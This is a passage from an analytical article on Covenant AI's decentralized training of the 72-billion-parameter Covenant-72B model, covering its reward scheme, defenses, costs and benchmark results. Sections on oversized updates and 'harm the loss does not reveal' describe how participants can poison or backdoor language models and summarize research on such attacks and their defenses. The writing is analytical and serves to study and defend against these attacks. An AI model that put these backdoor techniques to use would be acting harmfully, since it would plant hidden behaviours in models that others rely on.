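| Share of the reward | 9/13 (69%) | 4/13 (31%) | 0 |

Lidin and colleagues squared the margins to encourage operators to run one strong peer instead of many weak ones. Without squaring, A would get 60% of the reward and B 40%, and A's operator would still get 60% if it split its hardware into three peers, each with a margin of 1. With squaring, the three peers' squares would add up to only 3, so together they would get 3/7 of the reward, or 43%, instead of 69%.

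This example assumes that a third of the hardware earns a third of the margin, which may not hold under a game-style rating. An operator with two equal machines earns more by combining them only if the joint peer's margin is more than 1.41 times (the square root of two) the margin each machine would have alone. Lidin and colleagues show that processing more text raises a peer's rating, but not that the increase is large enough to make combining worthwhile.

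The rule also gives the weakest peer's operator a reason to register an even weaker peer. If C's operator adds a fourth peer that scores 0, the margins become 4, 3, 1 and 0, and C's share rises from 0 to 1/26, or about 4%. Learn Bittensor reports that the subnet removes miners who perform poorly, so the added peer might not last.

Squaring affects only the payment. Each selected peer has the same weight in the model, so an operator who cares more about influence than income should run as many peers as can reach the top G.

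Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied how to pay contributors who can create new identities for free. They applied one contest's published prize schedule to its record of results and found that a solver could have won $9,600 instead of $6,000 by submitting under two names. They favor paying for each accepted step according to the progress it adds, which makes extra identities worthless if the measurements are exact. They also prove that if measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, any rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will, on average, pay something for useless changes. To address this, they propose charging a fee for each submission, set at least as high as what a submission would earn on average by luck alone. Their model describes contests to improve a public record, not training runs, but Gauntlet's measurements are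 also noisy and no peer's share can fall below zero.

During the Covenant-72B run, peers received only half of the miners' rewards. Templar burned the rest, taking the tokens out of circulation, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* Miners are due 41% of a subnet's daily tokens, so about a fifth of the total reached the peers.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

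Templar first tested Gauntlet on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which it trained with DeMo, the method it used before SparseLoCo. In each of the run's 20,000 rounds, the validator tested five peers, and the 15 peers with the highest scores contributed to the model. Learn Bittensor gives 84 seconds per round, which would make the run about 19 days long.

Anyone could register. Peers received a script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round. They could change it, and Learn Bittensor warns that those who used it unchanged would lose their place. Learn Bittensor also reports that about 200 GPUs took part. If each had been a separate peer, the validator would have tested a given peer only about once an hour.

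Lidin and colleagues compared the result with a model of the same size trained conventionally with AdamW for the same number of steps. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three common tests of everyday reasoning and elementary science.

| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Conventional training | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

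The two models are practically equal, but the comparison is per step, and nobody knows how much text Templar's peers processed. If it was 200 billion tokens, they used two-thirds more text than the conventional run to get the same result. Templar's loss fell faster during the first half of training. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards led peers to process more text or tune their settings, but the final scores show no lasting benefit.

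The team also simulated the LossRating with three peers. One processed twice as much text as the standard peer and soon earned a clearly higher rating. Another paused for three rounds, continued from an outdated model and quickly fell behind. The simulation was a useful check of the basic idea, but none of its peers tried to cheat. The live run was a harder test because strangers could earn real money by fooling the system. A small model trained successfully under those conditions, but there was no comparison run without Gauntlet, so it is hard to say how much Gauntlet contributed.

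### Oversized updates and the changes for Covenant-72B

If peers can send numbers of any size, a single peer can control the average. For example, if 14 peers each send +1 for a parameter and a fifteenth sends −1,000, the average is about −66. According to Learn Bittensor, someone used such an attack to disrupt the whole subnet one Christmas Day (probably in 2024, since the page describes the 1.2-billion-parameter run as recent). The developers spent 48 hours repairing the damage and then strengthened the defenses.

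The 1.2-billion-parameter run had two protections. The software divided each update by its norm, a measure of its overall size, so that all 15 contributors counted equally. After averaging the updates, it kept only the sign of each entry and moved every parameter by the same small amount. Without the first step, the fifteenth peer in the example could still have determined those signs. Lidin and colleagues also suggest that badly scaled updates tend to get poor LossScores. But in their algorithm, the validator reduces each update to its signs before testing it, so the test cannot detect when an update is too large.

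SparseLoCo does not reduce the average to signs, so the size of the updates matters again. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled each contribution relative to the median norm of the group. If five peers send updates with norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 500, the median is 1.0, and scaling the last update down to that norm keeps its magnitude from doing harm. The mean norm would be a poor reference because the oversized update would raise it to about 101. To shift the median substantially, an attacker would need to control around half of the contributors. The norm doesn't measure how a peer distributes its changes across parameters, however, so in principle a peer could still concentrate them on a few sensitive ones.

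Up to 20 peers contributed to each round instead of 15, chosen from an average of about 24 that submitted updates. The text assigned to different peers could now overlap, which weakens the protection against copying. If two peers had the same text, the comparison with random text cannot distinguish a copied update from an original. Lidin and colleagues do not say how large the overlaps were.

The rounds were also much longer, with 20 minutes of computing instead of 84 seconds for the whole round. Any check that needs several rounds to take effect is therefore slower. If the 0.75 penalty stayed the same, a peer that went idle would have taken about an hour to lose 58% of its μ.

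In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues admit that a peer can still do damage with a single bad update before Gauntlet lowers the peer's score. Scaling limits this damage but does not prevent it. They found that many of the more sophisticated defenses add significant overhead or slow training.

### How miners gamed the system

Templar's miners have repeatedly tested its rules. According to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare recalled that early participants attacked the network and optimized their work in unexpected ways. Dare's lesson was "Don't fight your miners," meaning that rewards should be designed so that the most profitable behavior is also useful.

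Rejecting bad contributions is difficult even for a simpler task. After the Covenant-72B run, Templar started Crusades, a contest in which miners submit training code and validators measure how efficiently it uses a standard set of chips. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reported that miners "broke" the first version within a day, and the team had to replace it. The subnet now pays only the winner, and withholds the reward if it detects gaming.

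Crusades does not use Gauntlet, so its failure is not direct evidence about the training run. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues mention suspected copying as one reason for leaving out an update, but they do not say how many cases there were. The bigger disappointment was that miners innovated little. Token prices and the cost of B200 chips left them little room to optimize, and TAO Daily reported that performance no longer improved the way it had in smaller runs. The main argument for Gauntlet over exact verification was that miners would be free to improve on the standard procedure. That freedom seems to have brought less benefit at 72 billion parameters, while the opportunities for abuse remained.

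### Harm that the loss does not reveal

Lidin and colleagues also admit that their scoring does not detect some malicious behavior. The clearest example is a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to do something harmful when its input contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual word, and to behave normally otherwise. Random web text will almost never contain the trigger, so an update with a backdoor can get as good a LossScore as an honest contributor's update.

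*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors for the same reason. Its main finding is that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the model, which suggests that scale alone offers little protection. Normally, the attacker has to get those examples into the training data. A Gauntlet peer can do this more easily because it trains on its own machines and can add any text to what it was assigned. Averaging with up to 19 other updates would dilute the effect, but the peer could repeat the attack every round. Lidin and colleagues report no backdoor in Covenant-72B, though their checks would probably not have revealed one.

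Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on smaller systems, mostly during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a trained model to particular tasks. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected 16 participants who each exchanged small model add-ons with their neighbors. One participant planted a backdoor that made models refuse any request containing a trigger word, and averaging spread it to participants who had never seen a poisoned example. There was almost no sign of the attack for about twelve rounds, but in the worst case an honest participant's model later refused 78% of the triggered requests.

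An attacker who controls only part of a model during training can still plant a backdoor. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, divided a one-billion-parameter model among several participants and let one of them insert a backdoor it had prepared in advance on a full copy of the original model. With the trigger present, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. Decentralized reinforcement learning, in which models learn from answers that other participants generate, is also vulnerable. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) found that an attacker could teach honest participants' models malicious behavior with little extra effort. Its two proposed defenses reduce the problem, but using the models being trained to check incoming answers worked poorly.

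One defense is to test how a contribution behaves. In the system that Biswas and colleagues propose, neighbors probe each add-on with specially designed prompts, share the results and vote on whether to accept it. This reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors from between 48% and 63% to at most 2.2%, and it rejected no more than 4.7% of honest contributions. But the system requires an honest majority in every neighborhood, and it looks specifically for backdoors that cause refusals, while a peer in a pre-training run could plant many other kinds.

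Looking for statistical anomalies takes less computation but is less sensitive to subtle attacks. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, placed trusted verifiers between machines that each held part of a model, and flagged signals that differed too much from a running average. The method worked with up to 176 machines and four billion parameters. It caught strong attacks more often than weak ones, which is acceptable if the aim is to keep training on course. Like LossScore, it has difficulty detecting attacks that leave overall performance almost unchanged.

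Other researchers return to the exact verification that Gauntlet's designers rejected. *PoTS* (2025) proposes checking individual training steps so that an auditor can catch a backdoor during training. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee recheck a random sample of training intervals and makes participants put down a deposit that they lose if the committee finds a violation. This scheme can make cheating unprofitable as long as the committee is more likely to catch a cheat than to reject honest work by mistake. It deters people who cheat for money, but somebody who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose the deposit.

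Verification would also take a lot of compute at Covenant-72B's scale. A validator would need about eight B200 chips for 20 minutes to repeat one peer's round in full. And peers would have to follow a fixed procedure, so they could no longer compete to improve it.

Pluralis Research, a company that also trains models over the internet, does more of its screening before contributors join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter run that was open to the public. In total, 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer chips. A central service verified each machine's software before letting it join. Contributors did not need personal approval, but they could not freely rewrite the training code as Templar's miners did, and the run depended on that one service to admit machines.

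## Running the 72-billion-parameter training job

Covenant AI trained the model in about 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes of computing followed by a short exchange of updates. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them. The published figures imply that the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Some of those figures are inconsistent. The exchange seems too fast for the stated connection speeds, and the run took longer than the combined length of its rounds.

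### The model

Covenant-72B is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and its architecture follows Meta's Llama 3. It has 80 layers, each of which updates the 8,192 numbers that represent a token. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

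Covenant-72B has 64 attention heads, which look up different information in the earlier text. For these lookups, the model stores a key and a value for each earlier token. The heads share keys and values in groups of eight, which reduces the memory needed to store them to an eighth. Pre-training used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, half the maximum for Llama 2.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes from Google's Gemma 3 and has an unusually large vocabulary of 262,144 entries. A model needs a table to turn tokens into numbers at the input and a table to turn numbers into token probabilities at the output. Lidin and colleagues say that Covenant-72B uses the same table for both, but this is inconsistent with the parameter count they report. The calculation below uses the vocabulary size above and a feed-forward width of 28,672, both from the model card they published with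 the model.

| Part of the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Attention, 80 layers | 12,079,595,520 |
| Feed-forward, 80 layers | 56,371,445,760 |
| Normalization | 1,318,912 |
| Input token table | 2,147,483,648 |
| Output token table | 2,147,483,648 |
| Total | 72,747,327,488 |

The total matches the published count exactly. With one shared table, the model would have only 70.6 billion parameters, so the technical report's description is almost certainly wrong.

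### The training text

About 1.09 trillion of the 1.1 trillion tokens were web text from DCLM, a public collection of filtered pages. Covenant AI designed the run to be compared with large open models trained in data centers, above all K2. That model has 65 billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training.

The last 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the total, came from higher-quality text. Lidin and colleagues used them for annealing, a short final phase in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls quickly. About 27% of this text was instructions and responses, 20% was synthetic web text, 15% was code and 13% was mathematics. The remaining 25% was ordinary web text, which they included to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

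Covenant-72B was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), the retitled revision of the SparseLoCo paper, used a somewhat higher ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for its test models. At that ratio, Covenant-72B would have been trained on 1.45 trillion tokens.

Covenant AI converted all the text to tokens in advance and put it in online storage. Peers downloaded their portions ahead of time and replaced used ones in the background. This took little bandwidth. Even at four bytes per token, the tokens for one peer's round take up about 47 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for its compressed update.

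After pre-training, Covenant AI fine-tuned the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and instructions, to make a chat version. It also raised the maximum text length in two stages, to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens. This phase increased the total computation by just over 1%.

### Fitting the model into one peer

Each peer had to hold and train a complete copy of the model, so Covenant AI expected each to have at least eight B200 chips, which together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Training takes several times as much memory as the parameters alone, because the peer also stores a gradient, AdamW's two running averages and the error-feedback buffer. The table gives approximate sizes assuming 32 bits per number, since Lidin and colleagues do not state the precision.

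| Data | Size | During inner steps | During compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 291 GB | On the chips | On the chips |
| Gradients | 291 GB | On the chips | Not needed |
| AdamW's averages | 582 GB | On the chips | In main memory |
| Error-feedback buffer | 291 GB | In main memory | On the chips |

All four together would take up 1,455 gigabytes and leave almost no room for intermediate results. A peer never uses AdamW's averages and the error-feedback buffer at the same time, so Covenant AI's software moves whichever is idle to the machine's main memory, which is slower but cheaper. Main memory also holds a copy of the shared model from the start of the round, so the peer can calculate its pseudo-gradient at the end.

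The peer splits what remains on the chips into eight parts, a method called fully sharded data parallelism. Each chip permanently stores one-eighth of the parameters, gradients and averages. When the computation reaches a layer, the chips exchange their parts of it so that each has the whole layer, and afterwards they discard the parts they received. These constant exchanges are practical because the links inside a machine are far faster than the internet.

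### One round from start to finish

1. The peer takes 30 inner steps. Each covers 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 393,216 tokens, and lasts about 40 seconds. After 20 minutes, the peer has processed 11.8 million tokens.
2. It moves AdamW's averages off the chips, brings in the error-feedback buffer and compresses its pseudo-gradient to about 2 gigabytes.
3. It uploads the result to its own storage space on R2, a Cloudflare service. In the meantime, it moves AdamW's averages back onto the chips.
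4. The validator selects up to 20 updates.
5. Every peer downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the result to its copy of the shared model. The next round begins.

Peers exchange updates through Cloudflare's storage, so they don't have to connect to one another directly, which can be difficult for machines behind different firewalls. A peer uploads its update once, however many others need it, and the validator can fetch the same file to test it. But the run depended on one company's service. With 24.4 active peers and 16.9 selected updates, an average round required nearly 800 gigabytes of downloads, for a total of about 4.9 petabytes over the run.

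Lidin and colleagues report that everything after the inner steps took 70 seconds on average. Peers therefore spent 1,200 of every 1,270 seconds computing, or 94.5%. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

This percentage measures time, not how efficiently the chips worked. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. Processing 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes therefore required about 536 trillion useful operations per second from each chip. Nvidia rates the B200 at a maximum of about 2,250 trillion at 16-bit precision, so the chips ran at roughly a quarter of their rated speed. That left considerable room for improvement, and TAO Daily described Templar's later Crusades contest as a way to make the next large run cheaper and faster.

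### The 70-second exchange

The reported 70 seconds looks impossible at the stated speeds. Lidin and colleagues assumed that no peer exceeds 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads, and based their figure on 20 peers. Each peer then has to download 19 messages:

- 19 × 1.99 gigabytes ≈ 37.8 gigabytes, or about 302 gigabits
- 302 gigabits ÷ 0.5 gigabits per second ≈ 605 seconds, or about 10 minutes

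The upload adds 2.4 minutes if it has to finish first.

The numbers come much closer if the limits are in megabytes instead of megabits, or if they apply to each of a peer's eight chips. Either reading makes the transfers eight times faster, so the upload would take about 18 seconds and the download about 76. That is still slightly more than 70 seconds, but rounding or a somewhat faster connection could explain the difference.

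A smaller run shows the same discrepancy. Lidin and colleagues cite an exchange of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 peers and the same limits. With the same compression, each message would be about 0.22 gigabytes, and downloading 14 of them would take 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second. At 500 megabytes per second, the download would take 6 seconds, plus 2 for the upload. A mistake in the units therefore explains both runs better than a one-off error in the 72-billion-parameter measurement. Sarfi and colleagues call the run's environment low-bandwidth, but that could describe either speed, since both are far slower than the links between machines in a data center.

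The distinction matters to anyone who wants to take part, because many households can get a connection of 500 megabits per second, while 500 megabytes per second, or 4 gigabits per second, is more typical of a data center. If the limits were in megabits and the exchange took 12.5 minutes, peers would have spent only about 62% of their time computing.

### How Covenant AI responded to trouble

Covenant AI changed its training plan twice during the run. The round numbers below are the reported inner steps divided by 30.

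| Inner step | Round | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,500 | 0 to 50 | Inner learning rate rises to its peak of 0.00012 |
| About 80,000 | About 2,700 | Inner learning rate stays flat for 13,500 steps, then continues to fall |
| About 110,000 | About 3,700 | Outer learning rate falls from 1 to 0.65 |
| 183,000 | 6,100 | Annealing on the better text begins |
| 185,700 | 6,190 | Pre-training ends |

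The first change was a response to low participation. AdamW's learning rate, which sets the size of the inner steps, was supposed to fall gradually to a tenth of its peak during training. Fewer peers took part than planned, so each round processed less text. On the original schedule, the learning rate would have reached its minimum too early, and the model would have learned little from the remaining text. Lidin and colleagues therefore held the rate steady for 450 rounds, about a week at full pace, before letting it fall again.

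If the planned decline was to end with the web text, the original schedule had about 5,650 rounds. Reaching the target of 1.2 trillion tokens in that many rounds would have taken 18 selected updates per round, about one more than the actual average. This difference roughly accounts for the size of the shortfall. Covenant AI's *Covenant72B*, the model card for the second intermediate checkpoint, still listed this target after 420 billion tokens.

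The second change came when the loss and several other measurements stopped improving. Lidin and colleagues place this in the late stages of training, although it was only about 59% of the way through. They lowered the outer learning rate, so the shared model moved by only 65% of the average update each round. Smaller steps can help when a model overshoots good values instead of settling on them. But the other 35% is never applied, because after sending an entry, a peer subtracts all of it from its error-feedback buffer.

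Lidin and colleagues found that the lower rate helped. That is plausible, but there was no second run at the old rate for comparison, and the inner learning rate was falling at the same time. A second run would have been expensive, and Sarfi and colleagues considered even one matching conventional run impractical at this scale.

According to Covenant AI, the validator also sometimes ran out of memory because of the model's size. The validator with the largest stake stores the checkpoints that new peers start from, so when it failed, peers could end up with different versions of the model. A peer with the wrong version must download a new copy. At 16 bits per parameter, the copy is 145 gigabytes and takes about 39 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second, nearly as long as two full rounds. Covenant AI made the validator more stable and changed the rewards to discourage late uploads.

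When miners found ways to process text faster, Covenant AI shortened the time allowed for computing. This sped up the run and made Covenant AI's estimate of the number of tokens more reliable. But it also weakened miners' incentive to innovate, because a miner who worked faster soon had less time to use the advantage, while slower miners had to catch up.

### How many peers took part

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peer IDs whose updates reached the model. They consider this a lower limit on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one operator can hold several IDs, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part.

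Far fewer were active at any one time. The average of 24.4 active peers corresponds to about 195 chips if each peer had the minimum of eight, and the average of 16.9 selected updates corresponds to about 135. On average, about three of the 20 places were empty, although Lidin and colleagues describe participation as close to the maximum throughout. Low participation had also forced them to extend the schedule.

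About 31% of submissions went unused:

- 1 − (16.9 ÷ 24.4) ≈ 0.31

The 94.5% utilization figure does not account for this. If every active peer trained for the full 20 minutes, only about 65% of the peers' total time went into computing that affected the model. Less time was probably wasted than this suggests, since some rejected submissions may have been copies that took little computing to produce.

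Part of the surplus was intentional. Covenant AI set the rewards to always have more active peers than places, so that a spare could take over when someone left. The cap of 20 explains only part of the unused work. If the number of active peers was fairly steady, there were usually enough submissions to fill all 20 places, and the average of 16.9 means that Gauntlet rejected some even when places were free. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks and low quality as reasons, but give no breakdown.

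### Duration and total computing power

At 1,270 seconds per round, 6,190 rounds take about 91 days. The run started on 12 September 2025, so without interruptions it would have ended around 12 December, but TAO Daily announced the end of pre-training in early 2026. TAO Daily later gave the end date as late March, which cannot be right because Covenant AI had published the finished model by 9 March.

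If pre-training ended around the start of February, the run lasted about 142 days, and the average round took 33 minutes instead of 21. Validator failures could account for some of the extra time, as could longer computing windows early in the run, before Covenant AI shortened them. Or the exchange may really have taken 12.5 minutes, as the limits in megabits imply, which would make a round 32.5 minutes long. That is close to the average, but the match may be a coincidence, because the end date is uncertain and Covenant AI reported early in the run that communication took up only 6% of the time.

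The number of tokens also leaves a gap. With the average participation, the run should have processed more text than Lidin and colleagues report:

- 16.9 peers × 11.8 million tokens × 6,190 rounds ≈ 1.23 trillion tokens

The reported total of 1.1 trillion tokens would make sense if selected peers completed an average of only about 27 of their 30 inner steps. Covenant AI also corrects its estimates for failed uploads, which may lower the total. Its original target of 1.2 trillion and TAO Daily's figure for the finished run are both closer to the higher number. Without an exact count from the peers, either number could be correct.

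The six operations per parameter and token give the computing power that went into the model:

- 6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

With 1.23 trillion tokens, the result is 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the active peers, who averaged 24.4, all did the full amount of work, they performed about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, including the work that Gauntlet left out. The first figure is better for comparison with other models, because developers normally count only the computing that produced the final model.

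### What the run cost and what peers earned

Covenant AI did not pay for the peers' machines directly, and its technical report gives no total cost. At the low end, a B200 rents for about $3.40 per hour, so renting 195 of them would cost roughly $1.5 million for 91 days or $2.3 million for 142 days. Peers who owned their machines or had long-term contracts may have paid less, while on-demand rental can cost considerably more. This rough estimate excludes validators, storage, staff and earlier test runs.

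The peers' income is harder to estimate because they earned Templar's token, whose price changed rapidly. The best evidence is from after the run, when TAO Daily reported that the leading miner in Crusades earned roughly $5,000 a day. That miner received about 5% of the rewards set aside for miners, so those rewards totaled about $100,000 a day. Peers received half of that share during the training run. At the same token price and rate of issue, they would have earned about $50,000 a day, or about $2,000 for each active peer, compared with a cost of about $650 a day to rent eight chips.

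But the Crusades figure dates from after the podcast in March, when Templar's token had gained 444% in 30 days. At the price before that rise, the average peer would have earned about $380 a day, less than the rent. The best peers earned more than average because Gauntlet squares the score margins, and some peers may have kept their tokens and profited later. The calculation is too rough to show whether peers made a profit, but their profitability depended heavily on the token's price.

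## Measuring what the finished model can do

On common tests, Covenant-72B does about as well as K2 and Llama 2 70B, two models of similar size trained in data centers, and far better than earlier models trained over the internet. Its lead over K2 and Llama 2 on MMLU, the best known of these tests, appeared only in the last 1.3% of training. Better training text may explain much of the result, so the comparison cannot show whether decentralized training lowers quality. The chat version follows instructions well but is weaker than K2's chat version at several kinds of reasoning, and by late 2026 much smaller open models outperform both.

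### The base model's scores

Lidin and colleagues tested the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, on seven multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 25 |
| OpenBookQA | Apply an elementary science fact to a new situation | 25 |
| PIQA | Choose the better way to do an everyday physical task | 50 |
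| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a description | 25 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence | 50 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine | 25 |

The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. The test software calculated the probability that the base model assigned to each option and took the most probable one as its choice, so the model did not have to write an answer. On five of the tests, the software also adjusted for the length of the options, because a long answer would otherwise look less probable than a short one.

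The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row is a simple average of the seven scores.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
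| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 41.7 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B is level with K2 on average and about two points behind Llama 2 70B. It beats both on ARC-Easy and MMLU, and trails both on OpenBookQA, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Its largest lead over Llama 2 70B is 1.5 points, but it trails that model by 5.4 points on OpenBookQA and 4.5 on WinoGrande. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless describe its results on three of the four tests where it trails both models as slightly lower.

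Differences of a point or two mean little. MMLU has 14,042 questions, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), so chance in which questions were included can shift a score by nearly a point. OpenBookQA has only 500, so chance can shift its scores by more than four points. The test setup also affects scores. Covenant AI reported a WinoGrande score of 77.6 for Llama 2 70B on an earlier model card and 80.4 in the technical report. K2's MMLU score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 between the two documents, apparently for the same version of the model, a change as large as Covenant-72B's lead over K2.

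Earlier decentralized models are much easier to beat. INTELLECT-1 used about an eighth of Covenant-72B's computing power. Consilience, from the Psyche project, used about 60% as much as Covenant-72B, but its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Llama 2 7B beats Consilience on all seven tests with less than a third of its computing power. So a large decentralized run can produce a poor model, an outcome Covenant AI avoided.

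### What the final phase changed

Covenant AI finished pre-training with annealing, the short phase on higher-quality text. Lidin and colleagues tested the model immediately before and after it.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |
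| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |

Before annealing, Covenant-72B was about three points behind both K2 and Llama 2 70B on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues say that annealing improved scores on the more complex tasks and slightly lowered them on some simpler ones. Only the MMLU gain is large, and the change on OpenBookQA amounts to two questions.

The model may have gained knowledge from the new text, and it may also have become better at taking this kind of test. On MMLU, the software compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, while on the other tests it compares those of the text of the options. A model that has learned an answer can therefore still fail to match it to the right letter on MMLU. The annealing text included many instructions and responses, and training on them could make that matching easier.

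An experiment in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) shows how strong such an effect can be. After a three-billion-parameter model was trained on MMLU's practice questions, which are separate from the test questions, its MMLU score rose from 26.5 to 43.1, while its PIQA score fell from 74.8 to 71.2 and its HellaSwag score from 49.4 to 47.3. Covenant-72B's scores moved in the same directions, though much less. Nothing in Covenant AI's description of the annealing text suggests that it contained MMLU questions. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that a model can outscore another because it has had more exposure to a task, without being better overall.

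The K2 baseline may not have had a comparable final phase. Covenant AI's earlier model card labels it "Stage 1", which suggests that K2's developers trained it further. If so, the MMLU comparison is between a finished model and an unfinished one.

### "Competitive with centralized models"

Lidin and colleagues conclude that Covenant-72B "performs competitively" with centralized models that had similar or higher computing budgets. Taken literally, this is accurate. Covenant-72B's training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with about 5.5 × 10²³ for K2 and about 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, all calculated the same way.

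But these baselines are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, and developers have since learned to select much better training text. Covenant AI benefited from this by using DCLM, a collection that Li, Fang and colleagues introduced in *DataComp-LM* (2024). Their seven-billion-parameter model, trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM text, beat Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU with a seventh of the computing power. If Covenant-72B had a similar advantage over Llama 2 70B, it could have lost some quality to decentralized training and still matched the older model.

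In a longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, Li and colleagues reached 64% on MMLU with a seven-billion-parameter model. The run used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used for Covenant-72B, and the score was only three points lower. The comparison is rough, because their test included five worked examples and their model saw more than twice as much text as Covenant-72B. Still, Covenant-72B looks considerably less impressive next to this model than it does next to Llama 2.

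Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "not fully controlled". They suggest that differences in data and training recipes, rather than in infrastructure, explain most of Covenant-72B's weaker scores. This is plausible, but the same differences could also explain its stronger scores. They also point to small-scale experiments in which SparseLoCo did better than conventional training on some of the same tests, although its loss was usually slightly higher in the controlled comparisons.

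Web text can also contain test questions. Li and colleagues released tools for detecting these questions but did not remove them from the raw collection behind DCLM. Lidin and colleagues do not report checking for test questions in training data, which could have raised the scores of any of these models.

In the closest comparison, Covenant AI tested Covenant-72B and K2 partway through training, after each had trained on 420 billion tokens. Covenant-72B was 8.1 points ahead on ARC-Challenge, 7.2 on ARC-Easy and 1.4 on OpenBookQA. It was 2.5 points behind on MMLU, 1.2 on HellaSwag and less than half a point on PIQA and WinoGrande. The MMLU gap was about the same just before annealing, so Covenant-72B improved about as much as K2 on that test over most of the run.

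This comparison removes the difference in token counts, but Covenant-72B still has 12% more parameters and was trained on different text. The same number of tokens also covers more text for Covenant-72B, because its tokenizer has about eight times as many entries as Llama 2's, which makes its tokens longer on average.

### What a controlled test would require

To measure how much decentralized training reduces a model's performance, a team would have to train the model twice with the same design, tokenizer and text, including the annealing text. One run would use all-reduce at every step, and the other would use SparseLoCo. Each run would need its own tuned learning rate, since the best rate for one method may not suit the other. A third run, using SparseLoCo on machines the team controls, would separate the effect of compression from that of letting strangers take part.

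Google has done this for its own version of DiLoCo, in which groups of machines do not wait for one another. For *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), it trained a five-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, once conventionally and once with eight separate groups. The conventional version averaged 70.1 on seven language tests, and the decentralized version averaged 69.8. Individual scores differed more. The decentralized version was 2.2 points worse on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 points better on WinoGrande. Even a well-controlled pair of runs can therefore differ by a couple of points on one test, which is another reason to give little weight to Covenant-72B's narrow leads.

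The Google result is good evidence that infrequent communication doesn't have to harm a model. The team found the same in models with up to nine billion parameters. But the team did not test SparseLoCo's heavy compression or updates from strangers, and Covenant-72B is eight times the size of the largest of those models.

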